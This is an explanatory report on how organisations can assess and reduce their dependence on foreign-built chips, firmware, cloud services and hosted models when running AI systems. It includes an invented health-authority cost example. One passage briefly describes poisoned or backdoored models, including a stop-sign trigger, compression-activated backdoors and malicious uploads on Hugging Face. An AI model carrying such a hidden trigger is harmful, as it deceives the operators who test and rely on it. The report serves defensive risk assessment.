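# Trust and assurance for AI systems that run on foreign-built hardware and cloud services

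## What an operator depends on when its AI runs on foreign technology

The operator of an AI system is the organisation that runs it and is responsible for it, whether or not it owns the machines. A hospital that uses a language model to summarise patient notes and a bank that uses one to screen payments are both operators. Almost no operator builds everything it runs. The chips, the servers, the cloud service and often the model itself come from foreign providers, which are companies abroad whose home governments can give them orders.

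Politicians and salespeople tend to call the subject "AI sovereignty". *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) found that people use the term loosely, applying it to national language models, domestic chip factories and rules about where data must stay. An operator has the narrower problem of knowing what each supplier could do to it and how it would find out.

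### The layers under a model

The lowest layer is the accelerator, a chip that does the heavy arithmetic a model needs. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the accelerators in use, measured by computing power. Like most of its rivals, it has TSMC in Taiwan make its chips, and for years after the sale it supplies the software needed to use them. A designer could hide a function in the circuits, where a buyer would struggle to find it, or change the chip's behaviour later with an update.

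Every chip and board also carries firmware, low-level software that runs before and beneath the operating system. It sits in memory that keeps its contents without power, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology explains in *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), and many devices never receive firmware updates. Chip designers, server makers and a few specialist firms write it. Its maker could use it to watch or alter whatever runs above it, or to disable the machine. Regenscheid's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* warns that a successful attack on firmware may disable a system permanently or until the original manufacturer reprograms it, which would leave the operator dependent on a company it may suspect.

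The server board holds a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets administrators control the server remotely even when it is switched off. Aspeed, a Taiwanese company, had 70 percent of the world market for these controllers, according to the Taipei Times (2024), and it supplies them for servers with Nvidia chips. The firmware on a BMC often comes from another country. Firmware from American Megatrends International, a US firm, is in millions of devices from many server brands, TechSpot reported. One board can therefore have a Taiwanese controller and American firmware and be assembled in a third country, and the server maker usually handles the repairs. A maker with access to the BMC could do the same damage as an intruder, which according to the NSA (2023), the US signals intelligence agency, includes disabling security features, altering data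 on attached disks and spreading malicious code across the network.

The hardware runs an operating system, usually some version of Linux, and in a cloud also a hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones so that different customers can share it. Cloud providers, commercial software firms and open-source projects all make hypervisors. In a rented cloud, the provider patches the hypervisor, and whoever controls it can ordinarily read the memory of the virtual machines running on it. S&P Global, the financial research company, notes that a vendor can suspend or revoke a commercial software licence, by choice or because a government compels it, whereas any competent team can keep running and modifying Linux.

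The control plane is the software through which a cloud provider creates, changes, bills and shuts down customers' machines. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* distinguishes it from the data plane, which does the service's everyday work. Launching a virtual machine is a control-plane action, while the computing that follows belongs to the data plane. The provider writes and runs the control plane, and could use it to stop an operator's machines or lock its account. S&P Global considers it the layer that matters most for sovereignty. The control plane can be in a different country from the machines. For example, Amazon's tool for moving an application from one group of data centres to another during an outage has its control plane in Virginia, according to AWS's *Data and control planes for Region switch*. A customer elsewhere can still carry out an existing recovery plan without that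 control plane, but needs it to write a new one.

The top layer is the model. The supplier of a hosted model runs it on machines of the supplier's choosing, and the operator sends text over the internet and gets text back. American developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google dominate this business, though China has Qwen and DeepSeek and France has Mistral. The supplier maintains the model and can change it or refuse a customer. It can also read what the operator sends unless a technical measure prevents it. An operator that signs one contract for a hosted model also depends on the supplier's own suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon.

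### Four things that can go wrong

Tampered supply means that someone alters a component, or builds a hidden weakness into it, before the operator receives it or through a later update. The clearest cases involve software. In late 2022 attackers uploaded a package called "torchtriton" to the public index from which Python programmers install code. It had the same name as a genuine part of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, and the installer gave the false one priority. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that the package then gathered usernames, system settings and files from the victim's home directory and sent them out.

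Misuse of maintenance access differs in that the route into the system is legitimate. Suppliers need support sessions, BMC logins and update servers to repair and update what they sell, but their staff, or anyone who steals their passwords, can use the same access to read, change or stop a running system. Updates can raise both a supply problem, over what the package contains, and an access problem, over who can install it and when.

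An operator is exposed along the data path wherever prompts, outputs, logs or model weights are transmitted or stored and someone else can read them. A server's location alone does not determine who can access its data. S&P Global gives the example of a server in Germany that US legal process can reach because a US company administers it.

A supplier withdraws service when it closes an account, ends a licence, or stops shipping parts and updates. The International Criminal Court temporarily lost access to Microsoft services. *Europe's cloud sovereignty push gains ground, but US hyperscalers remain dominant* (Berro and Ersen) reports that this episode was cited in November 2026 as a reason for European buyers' caution. After the suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Adshead (2026) wrote in *Data dive* that the US had shown it could wield an AI "kill switch". A supplier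 can also withdraw for commercial reasons. Meinhardt and colleagues note that OpenAI itself decided to shelve its planned Stargate data-centre project in Britain.

The evidence for these four risks is uneven. Withdrawal has happened publicly, and criminals often tamper with software. Proof that a manufacturer built in a backdoor for its government is much rarer. S&P Global calls the long-running suspicions about some makers of network equipment largely unsubstantiated. The lack of proof should lower an operator's estimate of the danger somewhat, though a well-made backdoor would leave little evidence.

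### Trust and assurance

An operator can accept any of these risks on the supplier's word. That is trust, which one NIST glossary entry defines as a willingness to act "based on assertions by other parties". Assurance is evidence that a supplier or component will behave as promised. NIST's definition of *Security Assurance* describes it as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. For example, AWS recently announced that a test in October 2026 had demonstrated that its European Sovereign Cloud could run without any infrastructure outside the EU. A customer who has only read the announcement is still trusting AWS, but would have some assurance if they or their auditor had watched the test.

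A contract is probably the weakest assurance an operator has against a determined government. Microsoft and AWS have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of EU privacy law. Meinhardt and colleagues take these promises as an admission that US jurisdiction still applies. A contract may still deter carelessness, and it gives the operator a legal claim if the provider breaks it.

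A certificate records that an outside body checked a supplier against a written standard. One such certificate, SecNumCloud, is the French state's strictest qualification for cloud services and appears repeatedly in European tenders. A certificate's value depends on what the standard requires and how recently the supplier was checked.

Inspection means examining the technology directly, such as by opening a server, reading its firmware or watching its network traffic. It can find many flaws. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security team studied BMC firmware from data centres, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working attacks. An inspection that finds nothing is harder to interpret, since the inspectors may have missed something.

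Cryptographic proof relies on mathematics that the operator can check from a distance. Its main use is attestation, a signed statement from a chip about what it is and what software it has loaded. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, sets out the roles. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. A verifier appraises the evidence against a policy. The relying party, such as a hospital about to send patient records, uses the result to decide whether to go ahead. Attestation depends on a root of trust, usually a key that the maker fixed in the chip. NIST defines a root of trust as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". An operator that checks a foreign chip's attestation learns what software is running but still has to trust the chip maker about the key.

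### What AI adds to ordinary cloud risk

Nearly everything described so far would also apply to a payroll system, but AI makes some of these problems worse. One example is the copying of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights are files, so anyone who copies them has the whole model, including any adaptations the operator made. The original files stay in place, so nothing looks missing.

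Prompts are the other new thing to protect. Staff paste in contracts, case notes, source code and half-formed plans, and many systems automatically attach further documents to a question. One prompt log may therefore contain both personnel files and legal advice that the organisation otherwise keeps in separate systems with separate permissions. Encrypting stored data and network traffic still leaves prompts exposed during processing, because the model ordinarily works on readable text. Smith and Ingram cite a flaw in Microsoft 365's Copilot assistant that could have leaked data through the documents it consulted.

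Operators also have few alternative suppliers. *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, tracks only five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) because they account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia alone shipped about 65.5 percent of their combined capacity in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. TSMC manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips, according to IBTimes Australia's *10 Best AI Chip Makers 2026*. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The computing-power figures are based on chips' rated speeds, which real workloads do not always match, but no plausible correction would change the finding that a few companies dominate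 the market. Google has begun selling its own chips to other data-centre operators, which widens the choice a little. An operator that switches from Nvidia to AMD must rewrite a good deal of code and still depends on an American designer and on TSMC in Taiwan.

The supplier of a hosted model can also retrain or replace it, so the operator may get a different answer to the same question without having changed anything. Results from a test in March therefore may not apply to the model the operator uses later.

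More seriously, testing can miss tampering that leaves a model's ordinary behaviour intact. Smith and Ingram describe attackers who are less interested in breaking into a network than in manipulating an AI system's output, for example by making it slower, less accurate or prone to false alarms. They reproduce an experiment in which a poisoned image model recognised ordinary stop signs correctly but read one with a yellow square on it as a speed limit. In other research the trigger was compression, the routine step of storing weights at lower precision so that a model can run on cheaper hardware. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, can also be tampered with. Researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, in early 2024, and were still finding them a year later. Some common file formats can run code as soon as a user loads the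 model.

### Four hosting arrangements

An operator's dependence on foreign technology varies with where it runs its AI. It has the least control when it uses a model hosted by a foreign supplier, because every layer belongs to that supplier or the supplier's own suppliers. OpenAI offers customers in Europe and Asia data storage and processing within their own region, which shortens the data path, but these customers cannot inspect the model or modify the system beneath it.

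An operator using a foreign cloud region (a provider's group of data centres in one area) rents machines and can load a model it chooses, which changes only when the operator changes it. The provider runs the hypervisor and the control plane, and may sell extra protections. Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud, for instance, lets customers hold their encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud and revoke access to them. AWS went further with its European Sovereign Cloud, which is separate from the company's worldwide network and is operated only by EU residents, though AWS still owns it through German subsidiaries.

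In the third arrangement, a local company runs the foreign technology. In France, S3NS, majority-owned by the defence group Thales, runs Google's cloud technology, and Bleu, a venture of Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's. Delos Cloud is a German counterpart. Local staff hold the administrative access, and the aim is that a foreign government will have no company it can order to hand over the data. The software still comes from Google or Microsoft, so the arrangement protects better against foreign access to data than against the supplier withdrawing its technology. Nvidia sells something similar called an "AI factory", a complete computing installation that a national telecoms company often runs. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 25 countries with such projects by June 2026, including Ecuador and Vietnam.

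Finally, an operator can run an open-weight model in its own data centre on foreign chips. Its own staff hold the weights and passwords, and no outsider can close its account. Some buyers choose a disconnected edition of a foreign cloud, such as Google Distributed Cloud, which runs on their premises with no link to the provider's network, although Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about whether the separation is always complete. The operator could still receive tampered hardware or software. If a supplier withdrew, the effects would be slower, because the machines would keep working, but spare parts, updates and replacements would depend on another country's export policy. Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because of US controls on Nvidia chips. Running a private installation also requires a lot of capital and skilled staff, and S&P Global warns that it may not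 match the performance and range of the large clouds.

### Whose technology is foreign

The loudest complaints at present come from Europe. According to a European Commission draft from June 2026, quoted by Berro and Ersen, Amazon, Microsoft and Google held more than 70 percent of the European cloud market, while EU providers held 15 percent, down from 29 percent in 2017. Worldwide, the same three American companies held 61 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

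China worries that Washington will cut off its supply of American chips and that the chips may contain something hidden. Its government has pushed data centres towards domestic products. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* reports that Nvidia supplied 55 percent of the cards shipped there in 2025, down from the 95 percent it claimed before the sanctions. Epoch AI already puts Huawei ahead of Nvidia when market share is measured by rated computing power instead of cards.

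Americans have the same fears about Chinese equipment, and about engineers in China who help maintain American systems. The US also depends on Taiwan. A US bank that rents computing from a US cloud provider almost certainly uses chips made by TSMC, and quite possibly a management controller from Aspeed.

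## Listing the dependencies and deciding how much assurance each needs

A bank in that position probably wouldn't find TSMC or Aspeed on any of its invoices, because its cloud provider buys the servers. The operator's first task is therefore to list what it depends on, including companies it has never dealt with. It can then decide which of those companies' claims it will accept without checking.

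### Building the inventory

The operator starts by listing what it wants to protect, which for an AI system usually means the weights, the prompts and any attached documents, the outputs, the logs, and availability (the service working when people need it). Many operators also have fine-tuning data, the examples they use to adapt a general model to their own work. Deleting those files after fine-tuning may not remove the data from the system. Smith and Ingram describe attacks that recover training data from a finished model, including one that reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition system. A hospital that fine-tunes a public model on patient letters should therefore treat the new weights as confidential.

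The operator lists every supplier and subcontractor that can access or alter each asset. Smith and Ingram divide an AI system into models, data, software, run-time environment and hardware, which is a usable checklist for the machine itself but leaves out the services around it. Stark and Wilkie (2026) argue in *Sovereign 2.0* that an operator's exposure now extends to login systems, remote support, outside AI services and telemetry (data about a machine's state that software sends to its maker or manager). For example, an error report sent to a monitoring company abroad may include part of a prompt.

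The operator then records what each supplier can read, change and stop. Suppliers often have some of these powers but not others. For example, the company that registers a hospital's internet address can cut the hospital off but cannot open its stored files. The operator also records each supplier's country, which may need more than one entry because the supplier's headquarters, parent company and support engineers can all be in different countries. Stark and Wilkie recommend recording who can administer the system, from where, with whose approval and with what evidence.

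The last column records how the operator would notice a problem. The operator would notice a withdrawn service within minutes, but a cloud administrator who copies a virtual machine's memory may leave no trace that the operator can see. If only the provider has access logs, the operator depends on the provider to report the misuse. If the operator can't fill in this column for an important asset, it needs evidence from a source other than the supplier.

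Contracts and invoices show only some of an operator's dependencies. Adshead found more for 19 British government departments and 10 local councils without accessing any internal system. He used public domain name system records, which show where an organisation's email goes and which outside services may send mail in its name. Registration data showed who owned the networks behind the addresses in those records, and public logs of security certificates revealed forgotten subdomains. He found 2,823 connections, of which 466 led to Microsoft, 264 to Google and 137 to Amazon. An operator can run the same search on its own domains. However, the search counts connections without weighing their importance, and it covers only the public edge of a network, so it would miss a server's management controller or a hosted model behind an internal application.

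### What the existing methods offer

NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-161, 2022) is the US government's general guide to this work. It treats a supply chain as several levels of companies, each buying from the next, and gives the example of a manufacturer that runs short of parts because ransomware has hit a supplier three tiers down. Assessors begin with a scoping questionnaire about the supplier and the product, which NIST released in fillable form in December 2025. They then work through a set of baseline risk factors, estimate likelihood and impact, and combine the two into a measure of exposure. The guide leaves out many supply-chain risks unrelated to cybersecurity, so an operator worried about a government ordering its supplier to stop work will have to add much of that assessment itself.

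NIST also keeps a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, in which supply-chain controls have the prefix SR. The most important here is *SR-6 Supplier Assessments and Reviews*, which requires an organisation to review its suppliers at an interval it chooses. The review covers foreign ownership, control or influence, so reviewers find out who owns the supplier, who can appoint its directors and which governments have power over it. They also consider whether the supplier can properly assess its own second- and third-tier suppliers. NIST wrote the control with American organisations in mind, but a Danish or Indian operator can use it by treating American companies as foreign. An ownership review identifies who could give a supplier orders, but not what the supplier could technically do if it obeyed, and a locally owned firm may still rely on engineers abroad.

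The usual reference for the strength of an attacker is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American research institute. RAND interviewed 32 experts and sorted hostile operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. The definitions below come from RAND's text as reproduced in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

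| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicate; also an insider with fewer resources but real access |
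| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-backed groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the classes. A system at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 operation, and the higher levels follow the same pattern. The definitions are more tentative at the top of the scale, where RAND defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

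The scale does not fit foreign suppliers well. RAND studied the theft of weights and left out sabotage and loss of service. Its three lower classes also assume that outside attackers start with no access to the organisation, whereas a cloud provider already has a great deal. A dishonest engineer at the provider resembles the insider in OC3. A provider acting under its government's orders is harder to place, because the government may obtain with a legal demand what would otherwise take an OC4 team a year. RAND warns of a related problem, that organisations will find it much harder to secure weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power domestically. A customer of a foreign provider has, in effect, put part of its system in such a country, or at least within reach of that country's powers.

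Researchers have since extended the scale in two ways. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied it to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind AI systems, and raised the number of attack methods from 38 to 44. Their experts thought that attackers of every class could tamper with open-source software, but that compromising hardware in the supply chain was much harder for OC1 and OC2. That would justify checking software packages even at a small operator, but checking for hidden circuits only at operators that face stronger attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the top level, SL5, into draft requirements for leading AI developers. It adds to NIST's control catalogue and takes its hardware supply-chain rules from SP 800-161. A developer following it would rank its suppliers by how critical they are and pass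 its requirements down to their subcontractors. Few hospitals or banks need SL5, but they can adopt both of these practices.

### Estimating the chance that a state will act

Security planners ordinarily multiply how bad an event would be by how likely it is. That likelihood is very hard to estimate when the attacker is a state acting through a supplier. Many national security experts interviewed by RAND said that the great majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most long-running intrusions also go undetected for years. A count of known cases is therefore too low by an unknown amount.

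The cost of an attack is not a reliable guide to its likelihood. RAND points out that states build attack tools once and use them repeatedly, so the next attack costs far less than the first. A state that has already paid $500,000 for a software flaw might therefore use it even on a regional bank. An attack through a supplier may cost less still, and the decision to launch it is political, so a trade dispute could change the odds in a week.

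RAND's experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each method of attack was for each class of attacker, meaning roughly the chance that a single attempt against an average technology company would work. These ratings do not fill the gap, because they don't estimate how many attempts attackers will make or whom they will target. The experts also disagreed most about the cases that matter here, including OC4 and OC5 attackers and supply-chain attacks.

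An operator can leave likelihood out, score each supplier on what it is able to do and how much harm would follow, and protect against the worst combinations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take a related approach, describing what it would take to protect something against a given class of attacker and leaving each organisation to decide whether the protection is worth having. Scoring suppliers this way is attractive because an operator can establish most of the facts without an intelligence service. But nearly every large supplier could do severe harm, so a chip designer and a cloud provider might both score the maximum, and the operator would have no reason to deal with one before the other.

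The alternative is to guess the probability roughly and test how far the decision depends on the guess. An operator considering a safeguard can work out the annual probability at which it would just pay for itself:

break-even probability = annual cost of the safeguard ÷ (loss from the event × share of that loss the safeguard would prevent)

If people's guesses about the risk range from 2 to 20 percent, a break-even point of 0.5 percent means the safeguard is worth buying, and one of 60 percent means it is not. Their disagreement matters only when the break-even point falls within the range of guesses.

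The second method seems better for choosing between safeguards, because it forces an operator to compare costs. It works badly for harms that have no sensible price, but an operator can decide those cases on capability and consequence alone. For example, it may refuse to let any supplier read certain files, however unlikely the harm is. Jarnecki's *European Cloud Adoption for National Security* recommends that governments base their computing purchases on how critical the data and the workload are, which is compatible with both methods.

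### An invented case: a health authority

This example and all its figures are invented. A regional health authority in Europe serves 900,000 people and wants a language model to summarise each patient's record before an appointment. It is considering the four hosting arrangements described earlier. It would use a US developer's hosted model in the first, and in the other three it would run an open-weight model that it had fine-tuned on old clinic letters.

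The prompts are the authority's most sensitive asset because each contains a patient's record. The fine-tuned weights come next, because they might reveal parts of the letters. Wrong summaries could hurt a patient, for instance by leaving out an allergy. Losing the service would be expensive but bearable for a while, because doctors could go back to reading the records themselves.

| | Foreign hosted model | Foreign cloud region | Local company running foreign technology | Own data centre |
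|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read records | Developer and its cloud provider | Cloud provider's administrators | Local company's staff; foreign maker through a rigged update | Authority's staff; equipment makers through a hidden function |
| Who can change results | Developer, by altering or replacing the model | Cloud provider; publisher of the weights, before download | Local company; foreign maker, through updates; publisher of the weights | Makers of chips and firmware; publisher of the weights |
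| Who can stop the service | Developer or its cloud provider, at once | Cloud provider, at once | Local company, at once; foreign maker, by ending licences and updates | No supplier at once, unless equipment hides a shutdown function; exporters slowly, by refusing parts |
| From which countries | US, plus any country with support staff | US, plus any country with support staff | Home country and US | US and Taiwan for hardware; the weights' country of origin |
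| How the authority would notice | Reading: probably not. Changes: by repeating a fixed set of test records. Loss: at once | Reading: only from the provider's logs. Loss: at once | Reading: from logs held in the country. Withdrawal: a notice, then missing updates | Unexpected network traffic, odd test results, or nothing |
| Dominant risk | Exposure along the data path | Misuse of the provider's access | Withdrawal of the technology | Tampered supply |

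With the hosted model, records leave the authority in readable form every time a doctor uses the service. Someone could copy them without breaking in or planting anything, and the authority could not take the copies back. Withdrawal of the service is also a danger, but the authority would notice it and could recover.

The risks of the foreign cloud region are harder to rank. The authority can keep a copy of its weights elsewhere, so a closed account would mean a few weeks of disruption, but it would probably never know if the provider's administrators had read its patients' records. Their access is therefore the larger worry, unless the authority can encrypt the computation or has nowhere else to run the model. In either case, losing the service is the larger worry.

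With a local operator, the main worry is the maker's control over licences and updates. Suppose that losing the platform would cost the authority €1.5 million in extra staff time and hurried replacement. A second platform on permanent standby costs €60,000 a year and would prevent 80 percent of that loss, or €1.2 million, so it breaks even at a 5 percent annual chance of withdrawal. The authority's managers guess anywhere from 1 to 10 percent, so the decision depends on whose guess they accept. A cheaper plan is to store the weights and test records elsewhere and rehearse a move once a year. It costs €9,000 a year and would prevent half the loss, so it breaks even at 1.2 percent. The authority should adopt this plan, since only the lowest guesses fall below that point.

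What suppliers did before delivery matters more in the authority's own data centre. A laboratory offers to examine the servers for €400,000 a year. If an implant would cause €10 million of harm and the laboratory would catch one in ten, the examination is worth its price only if the chance of an implant is at least 40 percent a year. Nobody at the authority believes it is that high. The authority would do better to spend the money on checking firmware and limiting what the servers can reach. The most likely problem in this arrangement is a small domestic team falling behind on security patches.

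The authority sets a rule that no foreign supplier may be able to read patient records in the ordinary course of its work, rather than putting a monetary value on leaked psychiatric notes. This rules out the hosted model and the foreign cloud region unless a technical measure prevents the supplier from reading the records and the authority can check that it works.

### How inventories go wrong

A careful inventory can still miss subcontractors. NIST notes that commercial software often contains smaller components from several tiers of suppliers, and that users may have no way to detect a component with a known flaw. Suppliers can also withhold information from buyers. Computer Weekly reported that Scottish police forces using Microsoft 365 did not know in which countries their data might be kept, and that Microsoft would not tell them. In *Rewiring the state* (2026), MPs on the Science, Innovation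 and Technology Committee had to ask the British government what access the US data company Palantir had to patient data, who had authorised it and on what legal basis, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* (2026).

A shared identity service can make suppliers look more independent than they are. An operator may rent from two clouds so that it can keep running if one fails, but have its staff log in to both through Microsoft. Its inventory shows two independent suppliers, but losing the Microsoft account would lock staff out of both. Adshead found that Microsoft and Google each had a large role in British departments' identity systems, and concluded that mixing suppliers rarely gives real resilience when each controls a different part that the system needs to work. Some departments used a single company for both email security and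 domain names, so an intruder with administrative access there could take over a department's whole online identity. An operator can find such cases by tracing, for each supplier, everything that would stop without it.

Governments have had trouble answering much simpler questions, such as how much they depend on particular cloud providers. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, said that Amazon and Microsoft account for as much as 80 percent of the cloud services the British government buys, but that officials "don't know the exact level of dependence", as The Straits Times' *Britain's reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026) reported. The 80 percent figure may instead describe the whole British market. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026), a speaker cited the competition regulator's figures for that market,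 40 to 50 percent for Amazon and 30 percent for Microsoft, which add up to 70 to 80 percent.

In October 2025, a minister was asked how government cloud services were divided between Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He replied that this information was "not currently held" and that officials were building a dashboard of cloud use and costs (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2025). The following March, Onwurah (2026) wrote to another minister to ask whether the government would start measuring its dependence on foreign-based cloud technology. In its June report, her committee asked for the dashboard to show contracts by company, with their value, break clauses and licensing terms.

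Estimates of public-sector cloud spending differ by a factor of ten. A government blog post, *Improving public sector spending with the cloud cost data solution* (2025), put it at more than £1 billion a year, while Computer Weekly's account of the committee's report gave about £10 billion. The larger figure is close to one in The Next Web's *Britain's public sector runs on US cloud* (2026), which reported that £9.9 billion went to the big cloud companies or their resellers in 2023/24. That sum probably includes software and services that the £1 billion figure leaves out. A minister could not use either total to work out which hospitals would stop working if one supplier did.

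Old technology is one reason dependencies are hard to list. The official *State of digital government review* estimated that 28 percent of central government systems in 2024 were legacy technology, and found that most public bodies had no full register of their legacy systems. An organisation that does not know which old systems it has will struggle to list the firms that maintain them.

Keir Starmer, as outgoing prime minister, opposed publishing a list of technologies that needed British investment because it would mean "telegraphing our specific vulnerabilities to hostile actors", Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* reported. An operator's inventory carries a similar risk because it would show an attacker which small supplier to approach first. If the inventory is stored on the systems it describes, a supplier could also read it or lock the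 operator out of it. The inventory is still worth keeping, but these risks are reasons to restrict who can read it and to store it elsewhere.

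## Checking chips, firmware and servers, and limiting what they can do

An operator's inventory may show that its servers contain a Taiwanese management controller running American firmware, but not whether anyone has altered either of them. To find that out, the operator has to examine the equipment. Some kinds of tampering are easy to look for, but almost no customer has the means to detect others, so the operator also needs to limit what compromised equipment could do.

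### Where tampering can enter

A chip starts as a set of design files that describe its transistors and wiring. Security researchers call a function hidden in the circuits a hardware trojan, and one added by the designer would be in every chip sold. According to Smith and Ingram, a trojan in an accelerator could corrupt a model, insert a backdoor or extract information. Hiding one in a mass-market chip would be very risky for the company, because customers and rival governments around the world would have chips containing the evidence, but a government preparing for war might order it anyway.

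Most chip designers send their design files to another company's factory, called a foundry. Experts disagree about how easily someone could change the files there. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) argues that one person with access to the files could swap a few components and that the change would go unnoticed in normal production. A manufacturing specialist told Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, that many people would ordinarily know of any change to an existing chip, because the foundry's software requires approvals and its staff test for anomalies. Neither view rests on a known case. The specialist described normal procedure, which probably stops most lone saboteurs, but a state could order a company to ignore it.

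Board assembly and shipping are well suited to attacks on one particular customer. Smith and Ingram describe an attack that copied whole models by reading the unencrypted traffic between a server's main processor and its accelerator. Someone who can open the server could fit a device to do this. NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers, adding implants and sending it on. Such interception takes people and planning for each delivery, so a defence ministry has more reason to worry about it than a hospital does.

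Firmware updates are the most likely route of attack against most operators. An attacker can send one remotely, target a single customer and later replace it with a clean version. The manufacturer doesn't even need to break in, because it already holds the keys for signing updates that the machine will accept.

### Known flaws and unproved implants

In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, the widely used BMC firmware from American Megatrends. The firmware did not require a password when a request seemed to come from the controller's own server, and an attacker could fake this by altering a line at the top of the request. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 10, the maximum, and includes an example of a MegaRAC control page that was open to the internet. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, an intruder could use the flaw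 to install malicious software beneath the operating system, restart the server endlessly or destroy parts of it by raising the voltage.

Attackers soon exploited the flaw, and on 25 June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be exploited. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks and has an interest in making them sound alarming, but CISA's listing supports its central point. In 2019 Eclypsium had also shown that someone renting a whole physical server could leave malicious BMC firmware behind for the next customer.

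No public evidence suggests that American Megatrends introduced the flaw on purpose. The best-known claim of a deliberate implant is much less well supported. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to server boards made for Supermicro, an American company, and that Apple and Amazon had bought some of the servers. All three companies denied it, and nobody has publicly shown one of the boards. China also published no proof for its 2025 allegation about backdoors in Nvidia's H20 chip.

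An operator with a limited budget should deal with the known flaws first. It can list every baseboard management controller (BMC) it owns, replace default passwords, install patches and keep the BMCs off the internet. Blocking internet access would also hamper a secret implant in a BMC, which needs some way to receive commands.

### Checks before the equipment goes into service

The cheapest check is to compare each delivery with its provenance records, which show who made, handled and shipped the parts. NIST's inspection control lists several reasons to inspect parts more closely, such as a change of packaging, factory or seller. These checks can expose counterfeits and diverted shipments. But suppliers write most of the records themselves, and a chip altered at the foundry would still come with genuine records, so comparing them would not reveal the change.

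Firmware allows a more exact comparison. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. The operator computes the hash of the firmware on a new server and compares it with the value the maker publishes. A mismatch suggests that someone changed the firmware after it left the maker, or that the operator has the wrong version.

The operator should preferably read the memory chip with a separate device, because malicious firmware could report the hash the operator expects. Even then, a backdoor planted by the maker would pass the check, because the maker would publish a reference value that includes it. Baker and colleagues suggest that two parties who distrust each other could produce the reference value together by simulating a clean start-up on a system that keeps each side's secrets. Two governments might manage that, but a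 hospital is unlikely to persuade a chip maker to take part.

Signed boot, also called secure boot, repeats a similar check every time the machine starts. The first code to run usually sits in memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. This code checks the maker's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, and that piece checks the one after. A thief or shipping agent without the maker's key should be unable to get altered firmware past these checks, but people have found ways around them. Baker and colleagues list failures at Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia. A flaw in the permanent first code stays for the life of the chip. Signed boot also doesn't protect against the maker, who can sign a malicious update.

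Acceptance tests show whether such features work on the delivered machines. The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues would have buyers test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, though it does not say how large the sample should be. Testers would try to read the accelerator's protected memory from the server around it, check that its attestations are valid and try to load unsigned firmware, which the chip should reject. The draft also calls for physical inspection of critical parts before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

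A buyer could run the accelerator tests without a chip laboratory, and the tests would reveal a security feature that was broken or switched off. They would probably miss a trojan that activates only on a rare trigger. If the trigger were one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need almost 600 years to try them all.

### Looking inside the chip

A laboratory can look for a trojan without knowing its trigger. Technicians grind or etch away part of the chip and photograph the circuits with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so the operator cannot use the one that was checked.

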